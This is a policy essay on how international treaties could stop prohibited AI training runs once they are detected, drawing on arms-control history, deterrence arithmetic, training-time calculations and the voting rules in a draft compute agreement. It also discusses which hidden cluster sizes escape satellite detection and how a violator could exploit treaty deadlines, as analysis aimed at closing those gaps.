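# Enforcing limits on AI training compute after a violation is detected

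## Why detection alone does not stop a prohibited training run

A compute limit is a legal cap on how much computation anyone may use to train one AI model, or on how many AI chips anyone may keep where inspectors cannot see them. Proposals to slow or pause AI development often depend on such limits because computation is one of the few inputs to AI that outsiders can measure. A good deal of technical work goes into detection, which means finding the chips and working out what their owners are doing with them. Enforcement means stopping a training run after inspectors or an intelligence agency have found that it breaks the limit.

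### Chips, compute and a draft agreement

Current AI models are neural networks, which contain billions of adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the model's performance. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). AI chips do this arithmetic very fast, and developers of the largest models link thousands of them together. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, which performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision.

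*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a full treaty text for limits of this kind. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers want governments to halt work on AI that far surpasses humans. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires advance approval and ongoing monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs need neither. Further training of models that predate the agreement is capped separately at 10^23 FLOP, because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and anyone can download many of them.

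Under the hardware rule, any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared and monitored facility. The limit applies to each cluster, not to a country's total, so a country may contain many small unmonitored sets of chips as long as nobody pools or networks them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold is this low because 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, even on favourable assumptions.

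The training ceiling is also low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues give two reasons for setting the ceiling below that. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by roughly a factor of three each year. A ceiling that looks cautious on the day of signing therefore gets looser every year unless someone lowers it or the research slows down. (The draft restricts some research for this reason.)

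Because of the same uncertainty, a pause on frontier training, meaning training at or near the largest scale yet used, might well end in stages. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions that include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. These conditions are unlikely to be met all at once. Governments could instead raise the compute limit, for example by a factor of ten, study the resulting models, and then decide whether to raise it again. But that only makes sense if they can still stop a developer who exceeds the new limit.

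### Where things stand

As of December 2026, no compute treaty is in force, but slowing down has become a respectable idea in the AI industry. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed within days.

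These companies want something much milder than a halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was calling a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he asked for legislation that includes speed limits. Anthropic's own first step is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless.

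Governments have moved less, and their talks and voluntary promises give nobody the power to stop a training run. Beijing dismissed Amodei's September proposal as fearmongering, though Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think that position may change as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. The United States and China agreed that month to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, the two presidents agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same week, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*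 (2026). In the United States, six AI companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

### Iklé's question

Around 1960, the main question in arms control was whether to ban nuclear tests, and the debate was largely about whether anyone could detect a secret explosion. Fred Charles Iklé, a RAND Corporation analyst who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought this debate neglected what happens after detection. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects to come out ahead even if caught, so the consequences of detection must outweigh the gain. A few months later he brought the question to a wider audience in *After Detection*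 (1961), an article in *Foreign Affairs*.

Iklé divided the possible consequences into four kinds. World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured country may react politically. It may take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, which for a test ban meant resuming its own tests. Or it may go further and try to leave the violator worse off than before.

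He did not expect much from world opinion or sanctions. He wrote that world opinion was impotent, partly because "memory is so short". Sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and an injured government might well decide that its other policies mattered more than punishing a past violation. He also thought that political and economic sanctions would probably not work without military measures to support them.

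Restoration has a different flaw. If the worst a violator faces is a return to open competition, it loses nothing by cheating. Iklé summed up the violator's position as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Only the fourth kind of consequence threatens a real loss, but it also hurts the injured side, which has to pay for more arms and accept a sharper rivalry. To be deterred, a potential violator has to believe in advance that the other side will accept those burdens.

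Restoration looks even weaker for AI, because it would mean that the other parties restart their own large training runs. Governments that signed because they feared superintelligence would be bringing back the danger they had agreed to avoid, so a violator could reasonably doubt that they would do it. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building the technology themselves.

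Limits on training compute are easier to enforce than a nuclear test ban in one respect. A nuclear test is over by the time anyone detects it, but a large training run lasts for weeks or months, so a quick enough response can stop it before it produces the model the violator wanted. That option did not exist for the nuclear tests Iklé considered.

### What forty years of arms control added

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reexamined Iklé's argument in light of four decades of treaties. By then the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures. Many had mechanisms that Iklé had not foreseen: standing commissions to discuss suspected breaches, inspectorates, and a formal role for the UN Security Council as the last resort. Sanctions had become more multilateral and better targeted. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea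 for the United States, credited sanctions with helping to bring about that country's 1994 agreement to freeze its nuclear programme.

Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance, apart from those where the regime changed, as in Russia. His two main examples were Iraq and North Korea, and he didn't think detection was the difficulty in either. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council agreed unanimously that Iraq must give up its banned weapons, and it backed the inspectors for some years. Then some permanent members began to value Iraqi oil trade more than disarmament, and others came to suspect that Washington would keep the sanctions in place whatever the inspectors found. By early 1998, Iraq had divided the Council enough to rule out military action. On North Korea, China had made clear it would not accept sanctions, and neither China nor Russia would support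 a war.

Roberts also noticed that treaty members tend not to act against cheating that doesn't endanger them. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments took little in Iraq's. This should be less of a problem for an AI agreement whose members believe that a dangerous model anywhere threatens everyone, but it would be just as serious if some of them signed for other reasons, such as access to chips.

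Evidence of a violation can be disputed or wrong. In the 1980s the United States failed to convince its allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and Roberts thought this had done lasting damage to American credibility. He added that some governments find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it. Iraq, which Roberts also used as an example, had obstructed inspections for years. But American inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, so some of what outsiders had taken as established about its arsenal was wrong.

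### How large a penalty has to be

Some arithmetic makes Iklé's argument more definite. Let p be the chance that others detect a violation, and r the chance that an effective response follows once they have. Let G be what the violator gains from completing the run, and L the loss that an effective response imposes. Assume also that an effective response denies the gain, because the run stops before it yields a useful model or because the violator loses the model. The violator then loses L with probability pr and keeps G with probability 1 − pr. Cheating pays when

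(1 − pr)G > prL

which means that deterrence requires L to be larger than G multiplied by (1 − pr)/pr.

Suppose inspectors detect 90% of violations, but governments respond effectively to only 10% of those detected. Then pr, the probability that a violation is both detected and met with an effective response, is 0.09, and the penalty has to exceed about ten times the gain. If inspectors instead detect only 50% of violations, but governments respond effectively to 90% of those detected, pr is 0.45. This second arrangement deters violations far better despite much worse detection, because a penalty of a little over 1.2 times the gain is enough.

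| Chance of detection (p) | Chance of effective response (r) | Penalty needed if the response denies the gain | Penalty needed if the violator keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10.1 G | 11.1 G |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 9.0 G | 10.0 G |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.6 G | 5.6 G |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 G | 2.2 G |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 G | 1.1 G |

Detection still matters, because the formula treats p and r identically and no penalty deters anyone when p is zero. But p cannot go above 1. If an agreement starts with p at 0.9 and r at 0.1, perfect detection lowers the required penalty only from 10.1 G to 9 G, while raising r from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts it by more than half.

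The last column of the table shows the penalty required if the response does not deny the violator the gain, perhaps because sanctions arrive after training has finished and the violator has copied the model somewhere safe. The required penalty rises by exactly one G in every row. This increase is proportionally small where responses are rare but large where they are reliable, and in the fourth row the penalty nearly doubles. Iklé's complaint about restoration also follows from the formula. If a response only restores the earlier situation, L is zero and cheating is worthwhile unless pr is exactly 1.

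All four quantities are the violator's own estimates, and G, the gain, is the most difficult to deal with. A government convinced that superintelligence would bring it lasting dominance could value the gain so highly that no available sanction would exceed it, let alone be ten times as large. Against such a government, the size of the penalty matters much less than whether others can reliably prevent the run from finishing.

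False alarms also raise the penalty needed to deter cheating. Suppose a party that follows the rules still has a chance q of being penalized by mistake. Cheating is then worthwhile when (1 − pr)G exceeds (pr − q)L. With p at 0.5, r at 0.9 and q at 0.1, the penalty needed rises from 1.2G to about 1.6G. A government that acts on weak evidence to make its response more likely will therefore lose some of the added deterrence, because it will also penalize more compliant parties by mistake.

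### Mistakes and deliberate cheating

The formula assumes that violators choose to cheat. In "On Compliance" (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that this assumption is wrong for most treaties. In their view, states generally keep their agreements because they negotiated them to suit their own interests. When states fall short, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, a lack of money or staff to carry out the promise, and the time it takes to change an economy or a bureaucracy. Sanctions are costly and hard to sustain, and they do little about these causes. Chayes and Chayes preferred to manage compliance through regular reporting, help for struggling states, and procedures for settling what the treaty text means.

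In some cases they would be right about a compute agreement. A university department with three eight-chip H100 servers in one building has 24 H100s, which it must declare as a cluster under the draft by Scher and colleagues. Chips can also meet the definition of a cluster through their total memory or the bandwidth between machines, and an honest administrator could get either wrong. A poor country might not have the officials to inventory its chips within the 120 days that the draft allows. In such cases G is close to zero, and a letter with a deadline would probably do more good than a threat. The draft is stricter about training itself, presuming that any unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits aims at superintelligence.

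George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied to the managerial view in "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (1996). They did not dispute that compliance is usually high, but they thought this was because most treaties are shallow, meaning that they ask states to do little that they would not have done anyway. A deeper treaty, which requires larger changes in behavior, gives states more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement to survive. High compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence of how a deep one would fare.

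By that standard a ban on frontier training is extremely deep, because it would forbid something that companies are competing to do and that governments regard as a source of national power. The MIRI draft sets its ceiling below the training compute of models that were already in use when it was written. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom therefore seem to have the stronger argument about large runs, since nobody links thousands of chips and trains past 10^24 FLOP by misreading a definition. Chayes and Chayes seem to have the stronger argument about small clusters and late paperwork. Roberts similarly reports that arms control practitioners came to see compliance by willing states and by unwilling ones as fundamentally different problems. None of this evidence comes from an AI treaty, and nobody knows what proportion of violations under one would be honest mistakes.

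### Who breaks the limit, and how openly

A covert violation is a prohibited run that the violator hides or denies. The probability of detecting one, p, depends heavily on the size of the data centre. Scher and colleagues judge that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

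An open violation is a run that a state conducts publicly, or after leaving the agreement. Detection is then certain, so improving it cannot help. With p at 1, cheating pays when (1 − r)G exceeds rL, so deterrence depends on the response. Scher and colleagues say that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones, for which they rely on export controls, sanctions and, if these fail, more forceful disruption. Their draft also leaves existing chips in place so that people can go on using current AI. They acknowledge that this shortens the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to get from deciding to cheat to having a dangerous model. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, whereas a state that already has the chips could expel the inspectors and begin training.

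The chance of an effective response also depends on who the violator is. A company is subject to some government's police and courts, so officials who want to stop its run can enter the building or have the power cut. For companies, that chance depends mostly on whether the home government is willing to act. If that government is secretly backing the project, other countries are in effect dealing with a state.

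A small state has no police force above it, but it almost certainly depends on imported chips and has few ways to retaliate against a coalition. Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led by the United States and China, if both were seriously worried, could bring such states into the agreement or hold back their AI development. The record that Roberts describes is a reason for some caution, because the major powers could not stay united even against Iraq and North Korea, which were poor and isolated. The starting value of r would presumably be much lower against the United States or China, since either could retaliate against whoever tried to enforce the limit.

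## Calculate how long a response can take

How long governments have to stop a run depends mostly on simple arithmetic, which they can do before anyone cheats.

### The length of a run

The length of a training run is the total computation divided by the speed at which the chips do it:

length = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The table assumes H100s with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, so each chip does 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

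| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues get shorter times, such as 1.2 days for 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 chips, because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit. Newer chips also shorten the time. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, peaks at about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so 10,000 of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in 31 hours.

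The limit itself makes an even larger difference. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposed agreements whose limits on training compute range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two of the four also limit the speed of a cluster, which sets a minimum length for any illegal run. Andrea Miotti and colleagues propose limits of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP per second for a cluster, so a cluster within the speed limit would need over three years to exceed the training limit. Anthony Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, which shortens the minimum to about four months.

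### The response-time budget

Response time runs from first detection to the end of the training run, and it has four parts. Confirmation is the time needed to establish that the suspicion is correct. Decision is the time officials need to choose and authorise a response. Action is the time needed to carry it out, for example to get a team to the building. Effect is the delay between the action and the end of the run. Cutting the power stops the run within seconds, whereas a ban on chip sales may not affect a violator that already has its chips.

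For the response to work,

confirmation + decision + action + effect < length of the run − time elapsed before detection

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets deadlines for some steps of a response. A government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and 5 days to clarify it. If the agreement's Executive Council then calls a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site), the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The inspectors might therefore not enter until day 6, even if the Council decides immediately. The draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision or for the inspection itself.

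Even if another government complains in the first minute of a training run, a cluster of 10,000 H100s passes the 10^24 FLOP limit two days before the accused government's clarification is due. By day 6 it has used twice the legal maximum of compute. With B200s, it passes the limit before the accused government has to acknowledge the complaint. Scher and colleagues took the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model and halved its ten-day limit for clarifications, but they say five days may still be too long.

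A government can move faster by requesting a challenge inspection without waiting for a clarification, and the draft lets parties skip the usual preliminary steps in emergencies. Declared data centres should also have inspectors or monitoring equipment on site already, so confirmation there might take hours. The slow procedure is mainly a problem for suspected undeclared sites.

Longer runs leave more time to respond, though not always enough. Suppose a violator trains on 100,000 H100s towards 10^26 FLOP, which takes 29 days, and an intelligence agency notices on day 10. If confirmation takes 8 days, the decision 3 and the action 2, and the action takes effect immediately, the run stops on day 23, six days before it would have finished. With the same number of B200s, the run takes 13 days and finishes before the violation is confirmed.

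Much of the research on verification assumes slower violations than this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies ways to oversee the use of thousands of chips for multiple months. Five thousand H100s training for three months would do about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 16 times the draft's ceiling. Methods that work well at that scale might miss a run that ends after three days.

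Several sites can also share one training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that collections of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. Shutting down one of four equal sites would lengthen the rest of the run by only a third, so the response has to shut down most of the sites at about the same time.

### The legal limit and the dangerous scale

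Crossing 10^24 FLOP breaks the draft agreement but probably wouldn't be dangerous, since DeepSeek-V3 took three times as much. The deadline for safety is when the run produces a dangerous model. If that took 10^26 FLOP, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would still need 286 days after crossing the legal limit, and a cluster of 100,000 would need almost 29. A low limit gives governments time to respond, which is a good reason to set it well below the scale that anyone considers dangerous.

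The time available for a response is uncertain because nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous. A violator could also train an existing model further instead of starting from scratch. The draft caps such further training at 10^23 FLOP, which ten thousand H100s can do in seven hours. Making a strong model dangerous could take far less compute than training a new one.

The legal limit is still useful as a trigger, because officials can act on it without first agreeing about danger. The hardware rules provide an earlier trigger. An undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips violates the draft as soon as it exists, so a government that finds it before training starts has the rest of the violator's preparation time and the whole training run to respond.

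### What shortens the time

If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, a capability that takes 289 days to train on 10,000 H100s today would take 96 days a year from now, 32 days in two years and 11 days in three. If the violator also doubled its computing power in the first year, with more chips or better ones, the training time would fall to 48 days after that year.

Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of average progress at once. A response plan with only a few days to spare would fail if another change of that size occurred.

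*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their models, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumes on the first day of the pause, it takes 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits a year before cheating, it takes 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it takes 5.7 months. The leader has to detect the breach and restart its own programme within that time. Detection after ten months would be soon enough if the follower cheated at the start of the pause, but too late if it cheated a year in.

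These numbers come from a scenario with assumed inputs. The response in Gan's model is a return to racing, which Iklé calls restoration, and a coalition that wanted to stop the follower's run would have a different amount of time. The direction of the result still seems robust, because more computing power shortens any given run. But the result depends on chip stocks growing during the pause, which is why the draft by Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council cap annual chip production.

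With the payoffs Gan's model assumes, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter a government from cheating, but one that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Someone who thinks a single success could be catastrophic would want much faster and more reliable detection than deterrence alone requires.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that an agreement consisting only of verification can be stable if the other side can respond to a breach by leaving too. They expect such an agreement to become unstable and dangerous if breaking the rules at scale for even a short period could give a decisive advantage.

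### Where enforcement breaks down

As compute requirements fall, violators can also use smaller clusters, which are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory define a policy's enforcement breaking point as the compute threshold at which the policy stops working. They divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips from prohibited uses, keeping newly made chips from escaping monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They then ask which of these fails first as the threshold falls.

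They expect the controls on monitored chips to keep working, because inspectors can watch each facility and, as a last resort, the operator can cut its power. Controls on new chips should also keep working while so few companies can make them. The search for hidden chips fails first, as the table shows. The run lengths in the table use the same assumptions as before.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Power use | What an outsider might see | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
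|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building | 2.9 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 289 days | 79 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection fails below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents when nobody is deliberately hiding data centres. This rests on a single analysis of satellite images, in which a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed the four smaller ones. They can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if owners try to conceal them. Public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and they think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest.

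*Is a pause enforceable*, the paper's companion forum post, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But how many chips a run needs depends on how long the violator is willing to wait. A thousand H100s are hard to find and can reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, so a ceiling at that level is already too low to enforce. To finish a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year, however, a violator needs about 7,900 H100s, which is close to the size that satellites can pick out. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, then in a little over four years a hard-to-find cluster of 1,000 H100s could produce in a month what takes 10^26 FLOP today. Restrictions on research might slow that improvement to 1.5 times a year, in which case it would take more than 11 years.

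The paper covers detection but not the response. Its last resort, cutting the power, would also fail against a state that has expelled the inspectors and runs its own data centres.

### After the run is finished

A finished training run produces a file of numbers called the model's weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. An ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second can send the file to another country in under 15 minutes.

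Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored facilities, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the trillion-weight model. After a dangerous model has leaked, seizing the data centre that trained it would make the next training run harder but would not remove the copies.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then have to control inference (running a trained model) as well as training. They consider this more invasive and much harder to verify. A model that could do AI research might also find algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to keep weights from leaving a closely monitored data centre. That should help against theft and rogue employees, but a state running a secret project can copy its own weights at any time.

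Officials who stop a training run partway also have to secure its checkpoints. These are copies of the partly trained model, which developers save regularly so that a fault doesn't wipe out weeks of work. If officials cut the power on day 20 of a 29-day run but leave the storage behind, the violator can finish the last nine days' worth of training on other chips.

### Monitoring chips or reducing the stock

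Breakout time includes the preparation as well as the training run. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, and that the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. If others notice the building work, they gain at least that much time. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an agreement, while the draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months and the removal of the departing state's large clusters. A state that already has full data centres and ignores the notice period does not need the construction time.

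Governments could lengthen breakout time by destroying chips, but small cuts would add little time. A state with a million H100s could complete a 10^26 run in 2.9 days. Destroying half of them would extend this to 5.8 days, and extending it to a year would require destroying more than 99%. Scher and colleagues instead propose keeping the chips, concentrating them in declared sites and monitoring them. They also suggest slow connections between chips, which permit inference but make large training runs inefficient. A violator would then have to rewire the data centre first, in view of any inspectors still there. Permissions that expire unless other parties renew them could have a similar effect.

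*AI breakout time*, a forum post from September 2026, proposes choosing a breakout time first and deriving the limits from it. It follows the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the post recommends two to three years, partly because estimates could be so wrong that a planned three years turns out to be one. The stronger the permitted models are, the fewer chips can be allowed, because less progress is needed to reach a dangerous model. The author guesses that at current rates AI is only one to two years from fully automating its own improvement, so freezing chips and models at current levels would not be enough. The post therefore favours destroying the weights of some of the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6, but acknowledges that this cannot set anyone back further than the best models whose weights are already public.

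The two to three years are a judgement, and so is the estimate of how close AI is to danger. The connection between response time and chip stocks is firmer:

largest tolerable stock = dangerous FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × time from the start of the run until it stops)

If training runs become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP and governments can reliably stop a run within 30 days of its start, they can tolerate any one potential violator having about 96,000 H100-equivalents. If they need 180 days, the number falls to about 16,000. Both figures shrink by two thirds each year if algorithmic progress continues at the historical rate, unless governments respond faster.

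## Decide in advance who declares a violation and what follows

A government that detects a prohibited training run can lose days arguing about who may declare a violation. Treaty members can settle that beforehand, along with how much evidence a finding needs and what follows from it. Scher and colleagues set out a full procedure in Articles X and XI of their draft treaty, but it has a serious gap when the accused is a great power.

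### From first report to remedy

The first sign of a violation might be a satellite image, an intercepted message or a report from a whistleblower, whom the draft protects from retaliation. Any party can then send a notice of concern to the suspected government, with copies to the Executive Council, which governs the agreement, and the head of the Coalition Technical Body, which runs the monitoring. The government then has five days to explain itself.

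An accuser that finds the explanation unconvincing can ask the Council to help settle the matter. The Council can share information it holds, tell the technical body to gather documents, or hold closed technical sessions. It can also order a challenge inspection if there is "credible information about dangerous AI activities". The host then has 24 hours to let inspectors in, and during that time other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

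If the Council decides that a party broke the agreement, it can require more monitoring or new restrictions, make the party give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend protective actions, which are sabotage, seizure or military action to stop prohibited AI development.

A determined violator can exploit most of these steps. Once notified, it can use the five days allowed for an explanation to truck chips elsewhere, because searches at the gate begin only when the Council calls an inspection. It can also object to one proposed inspector after another, and a large country could use up its 20 inspections on false leads. An accuser who suspects that a hidden training run is in progress therefore has good reason not to wait for the explanation.

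Some of this could start without a treaty. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, and the officials who took part could receive a first notice. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* proposes a reporting window of about 72 hours, like those in aviation and nuclear power. That window would suit accidents better than cheating, since a large cluster can pass the draft's training ceiling in under 72 hours.

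### The accused can block the inspection

A challenge inspection requires consensus in the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either can block an inspection of its own territory. All "proactive" Council decisions need consensus too, so an accused member can presumably block a finding that it violated the agreement and every remedy that depends on that finding. It could protect a friendly country in the same way.

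The veto does not cover the most drastic response. Under Article XII, any party with "credible evidence" may take protective actions as a last resort, and the Council reviews them only afterwards. The United States could therefore veto a visit to an American data centre but not a Chinese cyberattack on it, and the same holds in reverse. Scher and colleagues hope that their deadlines are short enough for parties to wait for a ruling before they act, but short deadlines give a party no reason to wait if it expects a veto.

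The veto may still be needed to get both China and the United States into the agreement. An analysis from Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that China cannot accept rules that give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty. Better technology could ease China's objection. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a jointly checked data centre that could test claims about a computation without revealing its confidential details. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

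### What happened under the chemical and nuclear treaties

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council blocks it within 12 hours. Blocking it takes a three-quarters majority of all Council members, and the Council may do so only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, and an annex lets it keep them out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive, so even this procedure can take five days.

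Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), called challenge inspections the most significant aspect of the convention. Yet no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. An accuser risks exposing its intelligence sources, finding nothing and provoking a request in return. The lack of requests may be partly because the threat of inspection works, but there is no good way to tell. An AI agreement could reduce these risks by making some short-notice visits routine. The New START nuclear treaty allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each a year, and neither had to allege a violation to use them.

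Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, judges that the OPCW handled ordinary shortcomings well through informal clarifications, technical help and Council decisions with specific targets, until the use of sarin and chlorine in Syria's war split the members. In July 2020 the Council took up a finding that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" Syrian government forces had carried out chemical attacks in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), this was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally charged a member state. The finding came three years after the attacks, partly because nobody had settled beforehand who could assign blame. A Russian veto ended an earlier inquiry in 2017, and OPCW members did not give the organisation power to name perpetrators until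 2018.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XII Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance* makes the Conference, in which every member has a seat, responsible for serious cases. The Conference can suspend a member's rights until that member complies, recommend collective measures, and refer grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Scher and colleagues write that the smaller Executive Council can recommend sanctions, but it can only propose them to the Conference. Their own draft does let a small council recommend sanctions, which is probably the better choice when a training run may last only weeks.

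The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also sends serious cases to the Security Council, through its 35-member Board of Governors. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in August 2002. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed the first UN sanctions that December, more than four years after the sites were exposed. Negotiations took up much of that time, so procedure was not the only cause of the delay.

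A quick finding achieves little if the body that receives it has no agreed response. The IAEA acted quickly on North Korea. It asked for a special inspection in February 1993, North Korea refused, and the agency's Board referred the case to the UN Security Council on 1 April. In May the Council passed a resolution that only urged North Korea to comply. It did not impose sanctions over the nuclear programme until October 2006, after the country had tested a bomb.

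### Voting rules

Trapp notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention's Executive Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of its members because suspected violations need prompt decisions, which a consensus rule could easily block. The IAEA Board's 2005 finding against Iran passed by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Venezuela cast the only vote against, which would have been enough to block the finding under a consensus rule.

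Changing the voting rule does little for a Council of two, however. The table assumes that accuser and accused both sit on the Council.

| Rule for approving a step | Who can stop it in a Council of two | Who can stop it in a Council of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | The accused alone | The accused alone |
| Simple majority | The accused alone | The accused with four allies |
| Two thirds of all members | The accused alone | The accused with three allies |
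| Consensus without the accused | Nobody, so the accuser decides alone | Any one of the other members |
| Goes ahead unless three quarters object, with accuser and accused not voting | Nobody | The other seven, if unanimous |

Excluding the accused from a Council of two leaves the accuser to decide alone, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to sign an agreement that allows this. The Council therefore needs more members, or someone else has to start the inspection. The draft contains a possible model for the second option. The Director-General, who heads the technical body, can change the compute limits immediately if delay would be a security risk, and the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. A similar power to order inspections and short pauses would let inspectors start before a veto could stop them, if members gave up their right to veto the technical body's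 decisions during those 30 days.

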